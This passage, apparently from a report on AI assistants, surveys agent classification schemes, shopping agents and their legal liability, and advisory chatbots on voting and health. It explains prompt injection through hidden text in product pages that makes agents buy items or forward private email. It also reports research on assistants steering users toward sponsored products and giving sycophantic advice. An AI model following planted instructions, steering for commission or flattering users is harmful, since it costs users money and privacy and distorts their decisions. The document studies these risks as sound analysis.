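Ding and colleagues base their classification on the person being helped. When an older man misses a dose of medicine, one agent can remind him and another can fetch the pills, but neither identifies whether he forgot, was confused, or refused the drug on purpose. They coined "combodied", from "companion" and "body", for agents that follow and influence a person's condition over time. They sort these agents by the aspect of the person an agent tries to affect, the social relationship the person is in at the time, and the role the agent takes: tool, coach, mediator, caregiver, companion, intimate partner, advocate or guardian.

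This scheme identifies risks that autonomy scales miss. For agents that work on emotions and relationships, Ding and colleagues list dependency, the replacement of human company, and mishandled crises. They list the erosion of skills for learning agents and false reassurance for health agents. They also want users to see every change of role, so that a scheduling tool does not turn unnoticed into a behavioural coach, or a friend into a therapist.

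The scheme's seven aspects of the person, seven relationships and eight roles give 392 combinations, too many for a regulator to write rules for each. A role's name also doesn't specify what the agent can do. A caregiver might remind someone to take a pill or summon a doctor, so Ding and colleagues have to add authority and initiative as further dimensions to separate the two.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sorts agents by authority alone. An agent is delegated if it has a mandate, meaning that someone has authorised it to act on their behalf and can revoke that authorisation, and autonomous if it has none. A delegated agent becomes "symbiotic" when the mandate is standing and the agent keeps track of the person's situation and condition. The paper's examples are a program that plays games against itself (autonomous), a coding agent finishing a developer's task (delegated)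 and an always-present personal assistant (symbiotic).

The scheme helps establish who must answer for an agent's behaviour. It also distinguishes the customer, who can withdraw the agent's authority, from the company that runs the agent and can shut it down. It is less useful for companions, because it is unclear what a user authorises a companion to do on their behalf.

### Three assistants in every scheme

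Most of these schemes' inventors did not classify products like the three imaginary ones, so the placements below are judgements based on their definitions.

| Scheme | Bill-payer | Tax adviser | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Executor | Adviser | Interlocutor |
| Older dialogue types | Task-oriented | Question-answering | Social |
| Message types of Chatterji and colleagues | Doing when asked; uncounted when it pays unprompted | Asking; doing if it drafts a letter | Expressing, mixed with asking |
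| OECD scale | Acts unless stopped; needs approval above £200 | Recommends only | Lowest step, for want of a better one |
| Levels of Feng and colleagues | 4: user approves | 1: user operates | 1, if the levels apply at all |
| Tiers of the DRCF | Operator | Tool | Tool, except that it has a memory |
| Autonomy and efficacy, after Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | About 4 and 3 | About 2 and 2 | About 2 and 2 |
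| Roles of Ding and colleagues | Tool | Tool, or advocate in a dispute with the tax office | Companion or intimate partner |
| Authority, after Ferreira | Delegated; symbiotic if it follows its owner's circumstances | Delegated, one question at a time | Unclear |

The tax adviser and the companion rank nearly the same on every autonomy scale, but they carry different risks. The tax adviser might invent a tax rule that leads to a fine for its user, while the companion might become a substitute for the user's friends. A warning to check important facts would help with the first problem but do almost nothing about the second. The older dialogue types, the message types and the social roles all at least partly separate the two products.

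The social roles have the opposite weakness. They class the bill-payer as a tool whether it asks before every payment or never asks, although its owner can stop a mistaken payment only if it asks first. Sorting by function has the same weakness, since both versions are executors. It therefore makes sense to sort by function first, then by autonomy and efficacy for executors and by social relation for companions. For advisers, efficacy is more useful than autonomy, because they may all rank lowest on an autonomy scale yet differ greatly in how many decisions they influence.

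No scheme in the table separates a bill-paying assistant that looks for the cheapest energy tariff from one whose provider earns a commission on a more expensive tariff. Ferreira's scheme comes closest, because a mandate identifies the person the agent is supposed to serve, but an agent can neglect its mandate. Ding and colleagues discuss business models that reward dependence, but they treat them as a danger common to all their categories.

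## Assistants that act for the user

Shopping was the most common use of Muse in its first weeks, and nearly everything that can go wrong with an executor can go wrong in a purchase. Suppose a user's washing machine breaks and they tell an assistant to buy a new one for under £500, delivered by Friday. The assistant has the user's card, email account and login for a large online shop. It compares about twenty machines, chooses one, fills in the delivery form, pays, and files the receipt.

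### From instruction to payment

The assistant may misread the goal. The instruction didn't mention that the user's worktop is 83 cm high, and most washing machines are 85 cm tall. A £429 machine that arrives on Thursday meets every stated condition but doesn't fit under the worktop. Current models are good at meeting stated conditions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents using the newest models almost never failed when told to keep to a budget, colour or brand. The danger lies mostly in what the user leaves out, which the assistant won't learn unless it asks.

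Excessive permissions increase the harm that other failures can do. This errand needs one shop login, one address and a payment of up to £500. Users often grant much more, such as access to a whole email account, because that is simpler than choosing individual permissions. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says agents may make it harder to follow principles such as data minimisation (using no more personal data than a task needs) and purpose limitation (using it only for the stated purpose). In one of its scenarios, a shopping agent checks the user's bank account, or queries a separate financial agent, to see whether a large purchase fits the month's budget. Using the separate agent is safer because it can answer yes or no without sharing the bank statements.

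In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model takes in the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which instructions the assistant should follow. A seller could hide instructions in a product description, or a stranger could hide them in a review. An assistant that can only browse might then recommend the wrong product. One that can also pay and send email might buy it, or forward private messages to the attacker.

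Steering means guiding a user's choices towards what benefits the provider or a third party, and it can happen without an attacker. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them make a sale, which gives it a reason to steer users. Suppose two equally good machines cost £429 and £479, and only the seller of the more expensive one pays the assistant's provider an 8% commission. If the assistant picks that machine, the user spends an extra £50 and the provider gains about £38. The user still gets a working machine by Friday for under £500, so they see no reason to complain. An assistant with detailed information about the user can make the choice look even more natural.

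### Small errors over many steps

If we count each search, comparison, click and form field, buying the washing machine takes perhaps 50 steps. Let *p* be the chance that any one step succeeds, and assume that errors are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing *n* steps without an error is then

P = *p*ⁿ

An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time will make at least one error in about 39% of 50-step errands (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39).

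| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real tasks depart from this formula in several ways, some of which help the user. Agents can notice and repair their own mistakes, for instance when a form rejects a postcode. An agent that repairs four in five of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.2% per step, which raises its success rate over 50 steps to about 90%.

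Errors also tend to cluster. In the extreme case, an agent handles 99 errands perfectly and gets every step wrong in the hundredth, perhaps because it cannot read that shop's website. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but 99% of errands now succeed too. A developer who knows only the average reliability per step therefore can't tell whether 61% or 99% of errands will succeed.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Opening the wrong menu wastes a second, but entering an old address sends a washing machine to the wrong home. An early mistake can also lead to a bad result even if the agent performs every later step correctly. If it misreads a machine's height as 82 cm, it can compare prices, delivery dates and reviews correctly and still buy the wrong one. The ICO warns that working out why an agent acted as it did may require an intensive investigation of its logs, particularly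 if it made up a fact.

Finally, the formula assumes that errors happen by chance, but an attacker who plants a hidden instruction looks for the step most likely to fail. An agent that is 99% reliable on ordinary pages may fail every time on a page designed to deceive it.

### What buying agents choose

Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what makes an agent pick one product over another. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings. The researchers gave the agent a screenshot and told it to choose something suitable for a typical person. In the main experiment, they generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so any change in the agent's choices must have come from these features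 and not from the quality of the products.

They then fitted a standard model of choice. It gives each product *j* a score *Uⱼ*, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

P(agent chooses *j*) = exp(*Uⱼ*) / Σ exp(*Uₖ*)

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score and the second column adds 0.557. If all eight products are identical, the one in the bottom right corner has a 4.5% chance of selection, and moving it to the second place in the top row raises this to about 27%. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the third and fourth, so no single position is best for every agent. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

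The agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label and much more likely to choose one with an "Overall Pick" badge, an endorsement the platform can award as it likes. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the label lowered that chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model, and the badge raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who won the badge could raise the price by 92% without losing sales.

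They also sometimes missed the better deal. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. These errors were less common with larger differences and newer models. But a new model can also suddenly change an agent's preferences. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

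Sellers can exploit these preferences without lying. When another AI model rewrote a product's description, with instructions not to invent features, the product's average share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points.

The mock shop had no detailed product pages, and in most tests the agent had no information about its user. Allouah and colleagues also had no human comparison group, and people favour products at the top of a page too. The results therefore don't show that agents shop worse than people. But they do show that one provider's software can bias millions of purchases in the same direction, whereas human shoppers' individual biases partly cancel out.

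### A market of agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University, simulated a market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. Up to 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents that represented invented restaurants or building contractors. A customer agent looking for, say, a particular dish at a restaurant with live music searched a directory, messaged businesses, received offers and paid for one.

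The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

U = V × F − P

V is the order's value to the customer, set at twice its average price, so V is $40 for a meal that costs $20 on average. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. If the agent pays $18 for the right meal, the customer gains $22. If it pays $18 at a restaurant without the required live music, the customer loses the whole $18.

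When the directory returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search. Longer lists of results also reduced customers' total gain. Going from 3 results to 100 cut it by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

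They also rarely waited for a second offer. They accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. In a real market, this would reward businesses for answering quickly more than for cooking well or charging less.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat, using fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. After a prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the cheating business, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful version of the injection. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these, but a cheap assistant may well run on a smaller model, and its user can't easily find out which model it uses.

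By October 2026, more research on such tactics had appeared. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, describes an experiment called ABxLab that varied prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages. These changes caused large, predictable shifts in what agents chose. The paper also cites evidence that sellers can plant text that makes commercial search assistants promote their own products and discredit their competitors'. Each seller has a reason to plant such text, but as more sellers do so, the assistants recommend everyone's products less often.

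### When the provider does the steering

A provider can put a sponsor's interests into an assistant's own instructions, so an AI buyer may not protect its user from advertising. The agents in the mock shop penalized sponsored products, but they encountered the advertising only as a label on a page.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on 2,012 regular ebook readers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

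| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Higher place in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in the chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion nearly tripled the rate, while placement alone had little effect. The effect of the warning and labels was too small to rule out chance. Participants who noticed the persuasion could usually name the promoted books, but fewer than a quarter of all participants noticed it.

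It is harder to tell how much the participants lost. They could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) rightly stresses this limit on the finding. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the rest on average, but a real sponsor may pay because its product would not sell on its merits. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

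By the first-effect test, the chatbot in this experiment was an adviser, because a person made the final choice. An executor given the same instructions could buy the sponsored product without persuading anyone.

An assistant can also steer a user before it recommends anything, through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation* tests this idea on simulated shoppers rather than people. An assistant might ask how fast a washing machine should spin, because a sponsor's machine spins fast, and never ask about running costs. Every later recommendation would then match the user's answers, even though the questions favored the sponsor.

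### Who owes the money

If the assistant orders the wrong machine, the user will usually owe the shop for it. A computer program is not a legal person and cannot be a party to a contract, so courts generally treat an automated order as the act of whoever set the program to work. English courts judge agreement by outward appearances, and an order placed from the user's account with the user's card looks like the user's own. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

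A user has more options when a human buyer overspends than when a software assistant does. The user can reject the deal if the shop had no reason to think the buyer had authority to make it, and can otherwise sue the buyer. Software cannot pay compensation, so the user has to seek it from the provider, whose terms may limit what it owes.

A seller generally cannot enforce a deal if it knew that the buyer had made a mistake about the terms, but this rule is awkward to apply to machines. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer on the winning side had known when writing the program, found no knowledge of any mistake, and held that the contracts were valid. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to an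 assistant built on a foundation model, because the people who trained the model did not have the particular sale in mind.

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, and a bank that refuses must prove that the customer authorised it. The customer may have to bear the first £35, or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with a password or card. But a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, so a user who approves a purchase with a fingerprint has consented even if they didn't look at the screen.

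A user who gave the assistant standing permission to spend up to £500 has probably consented to it buying a £429 machine that doesn't fit. If the assistant spends £700, or a hidden instruction makes it buy something for a stranger, the user has a much better claim. The bank may answer that it received the correct login, and that the user was negligent in giving the login to an assistant. It is unclear how UK courts would resolve this.

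American rules on debit cards look less favourable to the customer. They treat a payment as unauthorised only if a person other than the account holder made it without authority. A payment by someone to whom the holder gave the card doesn't count, unless the holder has told the bank to stop that person's payments. If the assistant is just a tool, the holder made the payment, and if it counts as a person, the holder gave it the card. Either way, the customer seems to bear the loss from an assistant's mistake.

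Returning goods is often easier than disputing the payment with the bank. UK buyers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery, for any reason, although they may have to pay for the return. This right doesn't cover fresh food, made-to-measure goods or hotel bookings for fixed dates. A user can therefore lose more money when an assistant books the wrong hotel than when it buys the wrong washing machine at the same price.

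### The UK regulators

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer and competition law, published *Agentic AI and consumers* in March 2026. The CMA expects that an agent that compares tariffs and cancels unused subscriptions would most help households with the least time or confidence to do this themselves. But the CMA also warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and that even a faithful one can make costly errors. People who delegate for a long time may also become worse at noticing that something has gone wrong.

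Some of the dangers it describes affect whole markets. A user whose preferences and history are stored with one provider may find it hard to leave. If many businesses let agents set their prices, the agents may learn to avoid undercutting one another, even if the firms have no agreement to do so.

The CMA considers that existing law covers much of this. Consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision, and an agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers against their economic interests is likely to break it. But the law does not require a provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as a duty of loyalty would. The CMA's worked example is an agent that manages someone's shopping, subscriptions and household finances. The recommended safeguards include disclosing incentives and affiliations, requiring confirmation of high-risk actions, keeping audit logs,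 and making clear who is liable if the agent goes beyond its customer's instructions.

Of these, audit logs may matter most for steering. The buyer of the £479 machine will not complain, and a regulator looking at this one purchase would see nothing wrong. A bias towards sellers that pay the provider appears only across many purchases, and the provider holds those records.

The ICO's report is part of a series on emerging technology and sets no formal requirements, though the ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO thinks customers' agents may eventually anticipate needs, negotiate prices directly with sellers and perhaps even look for loans to offer the shopper. A loan would considerably increase the shopper's risk, because returning the purchase would not necessarily cancel the loan.

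### Whether a shop can refuse an agent

Unlike the shops discussed so far, Amazon is unwilling to serve AI assistants. Its dispute with the AI company Perplexity has produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on AI agents and anti-hacking law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it did not allow such tools in its store. Perplexity launched it anyway and declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026),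 Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August. The Act punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. From these facts, the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is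 a tool.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. But the court limited its ruling to this design and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court let the ruling stand on 10 September.

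Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case continues in the district court. Ropes & Gray describe a precedent that should worry Perplexity, in which the data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's hacking claim over the copying of public profiles but lost on breach of LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ ended up with a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent ban.

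Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta refused. Over the weekend before the new complaint, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to as customers. Constantin reports that Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

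Under the notice, the customer was responsible for the breach, although Meta designed the agent. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity ruling may not help Muse much either, because it depended on the user's own machine contacting Amazon, while Muse and OpenAI's Dots run on their providers' cloud computers. A court could decide that the company whose computers connect to the store is the one accessing it.

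Shops have mixed reasons for refusing agents. They have a fair interest in knowing who is logging in to their customers' accounts. But they also earn money by steering human shoppers, and an agent that skips the advertisements threatens that income. If every large shop admitted only its own agent, users would be replacing an assistant that might favour sellers with one that works for the seller.

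### Limits, approvals and returns

A provider can limit many of these harms without making the model more reliable, by capping what the assistant spends, asking the user to approve each purchase, and preferring sellers that accept returns. A payment token that fails above £500 blocks a £700 purchase whatever the cause, so the user has no charge to dispute with the bank. Returns help even if nobody checked the purchase when it was made, because the user will notice on delivery that a machine doesn't fit. Bansal and colleagues also favour keeping people in charge of critical actions and giving an agent more freedom only as it proves trustworthy.

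These controls work much better against some failures than others:

| Failure | Spending limit | Approval screen | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is too tall | No help | Helps if it gives the height and the user checks | Works, less the cost of collection |
| Assistant enters an old address | No help | Helps if the user reads it | Works only if someone recovers the machine |
| Hidden instruction forwards private email | No help | Helps only if sending email also needs approval | Impossible |
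| Assistant picks a dearer machine for the commission | Limits the loss | Little help, since the machine looks fine | Little help, since the user is content |

Spending limits also fail to cap total spending if they apply only to single purchases. An assistant limited to £50 per purchase can spend £450 by making ten purchases of £45.

The usual objection to approval screens is that people press the button without reading. Suppose one purchase in 50 is wrong, and a user who reads the screen properly spots nine mistakes in ten. If the user reads every screen, only one purchase in 500 goes through wrong. If they read one screen in five, they catch 18% of the mistakes and about one purchase in 61 goes through wrong, which is hardly better than having no screen. Asking for approval more often may make things worse, because users then give each screen less attention. Feng and colleagues gave a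 similar warning about users whose only job is to approve. Such a user can still lose the right to a refund by pressing the button.

Careful reading doesn't prevent steering either. Participants in the ebook experiment chose for themselves, and most still picked a sponsored book when the screen labelled it as sponsored. If the assistant selects the options and writes the summary, the user can check only what the assistant shows.

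A better design would ask the user rarely, and only when it matters. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) divides shopping into steps, from recommending through filling a basket to paying, and examines how far an agent may go without checking with the user. The test instructions pressure the agent by saying that the user wants the item bought and doesn't want interruptions. A second, cheaper model then reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, not those instructions. If that information doesn't justify the purchase, the software makes the agent stop and ask. Such a check could catch the machine that is too tall, provided that the user had mentioned the worktop.

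## Assistants that give advice

Bad advice causes harm only when the user acts on it, which gives the user a chance to catch the mistake first. For example, an assistant that recommends a washing machine too tall for the kitchen does no harm until the user orders it. Because the user makes the decision, blame also tends to shift away from the provider, which can say that the user was free to ignore the advice.

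That freedom protects people only if they can judge the advice, and people mostly seek advice on matters they can't judge for themselves. Suppose someone with back pain asks an assistant how much ibuprofen they can take. The exchange can go wrong in four ways:

- The content is wrong. The assistant gives a daily maximum that is too high.
- The user leaves out a fact without knowing that it matters. The maximum is right for a healthy adult, but this user takes warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen risky.
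- The assistant is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The user would rather not bother a doctor about the numbness in their legs, and the assistant agrees that it's probably nothing.
- The user relies on the assistant too much. The leaflet in the packet contradicts it, and the user never looks.

Over-reliance does no damage while the advice is good. It matters because it lets the other faults through.

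### Wrong answers about voting

Voting rules are a good way to test the content of advice because officials publish the correct answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

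*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an NPR story, reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit that ran the test says it compared those answers with Claude's web answers and found them similar.

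In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones. A voter who believes a late deadline has little reason to check it until the real one has passed. Even a very capable model can make this kind of mistake if it repeats last year's date instead of looking up this year's.

A second test found a similar error rate. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, classed 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate or outdated answers made up 12% of all answers, including two in which Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late.

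NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but when the reporters, posing as liberal and conservative voters, said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave them lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to provoke this response, and Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September.

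These error rates need a comparison, because voters who don't ask a chatbot will get their information elsewhere, and that may be wrong too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* made this comparison around the 2024 general election and found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. The study concerned political issues, though, and a roughly correct answer is less useful for a deadline than for a topic like immigration policy.

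### What a model knows and what its users gain

In medicine, the best systems now do far better than general doctors on difficult simulated cases. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced a study published in *Science* on 22 October. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, like a panel of doctors.

An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step consultations. The doctor or AI system decides what to ask, which medical tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case record and provides information on request.

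Microsoft's MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases in a benchmark. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists. Specialists or whole teams would normally handle the harder cases, according to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026).

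Bean and colleagues instead gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever source the person would normally use. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than the control group, as Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*.

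| | Microsoft | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what information comes out | The AI, by questioning a complete record | The user, by choosing what to type |
| Who gives the final answer | The AI | The user |
| Models | Several; GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024 |
| Result | 83%, against 36% for physicians with references | Under 34.5%, against 94.9% for the models alone |

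The models in the British study are old, but newer ones won't necessarily do better with users, because lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. The models scored 94.9% on their own, so a perfect model would have gained only about five percentage points, while people using the models scored some 60 points lower than the models alone. A newer model can recover those 60 points only by drawing more information out of its user or by answering more clearly. Microsoft's study doesn't measure either skill with real patients, because its Gatekeeper has the whole case record and doesn't forget a symptom or stop reading halfway through a reply. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system.

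Doctors also fail to get the full benefit of a model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, access raised physicians' scores on patient-care decisions but slowed them down. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using AI still weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

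A newer trial with patients ran on Google's health app from November 2025 to May 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two structured agents, built to help people prepare for an appointment, with a chatbot given only minimal instructions. This design can show whether a better interview helps, but not whether patients do better with an AI system than without one, because every participant had one.

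### Facts the user leaves out

A doctor normally asks questions before giving advice. Hua and colleagues tested whether assistants do the same, using four cases written by physicians and models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in July 2026. In one case, the patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. It emerges only later that they have diabetes, have skipped their insulin and are breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

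In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply offered home treatment before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or medicines. All three did better when the patient's first message was "chest hurt", responding with warnings and questions, so patients are most at risk when a serious condition sounds minor.

The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask questions first, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to the right level of care, and write a summary for a clinician. Premature advice fell from 9 runs to none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start, so an assistant can ask several sensible questions and still miss the most important one. The experiment shows that this problem occurs, but four cases with one run for each combination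 are too few to estimate how common it is.

The same weakness appeared in a larger test, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), which has 500 cases built from medical dialogues and similar sources and reveals each case in stages. At each stage the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or send the patient for urgent care. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and practical, the 11 models asked for information in only 33.5% of the replies where they should have. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases, and the human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee, so the answer key is less authoritative than one from a panel of experienced doctors.

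Missing facts and poor judgement can both lead an assistant to misjudge urgency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios. The product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the cases people could have managed at home. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to change if friends or relatives played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

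More recent models may do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test limited to respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 4.7% of its answers and in 8% of those about high-risk cases. The two tests used different cases, so better models can't account for all of the difference.

All these tests use invented or rewritten patient cases. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) instead examined 15,555 real health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. About one in five conversations counted as high-risk, meaning that at least one reply scored 3 or less.

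The judge then re-rated the replies using a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were unsafe for that user. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. A lifting routine that suits most people can injure someone who has recently had surgery, and in many of these cases the user had already told ChatGPT about the condition.

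No clinician scored the conversations, and the ratings measure risk, not injuries. The high-risk share rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but that doesn't necessarily mean ChatGPT was becoming more dangerous. The worst reply determines a conversation's score, so longer conversations have more chances to be rated high-risk. People may also have brought harder questions to better models.

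### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy is hard for users to notice because the advice is welcome. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 models' responses to accounts of personal conduct with people's responses to similar accounts. The models endorsed the user's behaviour about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

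The researchers then ran two experiments with about 1,600 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a written conflict and read either a sycophantic or a more balanced reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of a chatbot. After sycophantic advice, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

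Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic advice as better, trusted its source more and were more willing to use it again. Providers that train models on users' ratings may therefore teach them to flatter, and a provider that corrects this may lose customers to one that doesn't. The experiments measured what people intended to do about a conflict, and some may have apologised anyway once they had calmed down. Still, the other person in the conflict has no say in the conversation and may suffer much of the harm.

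### Over-reliance

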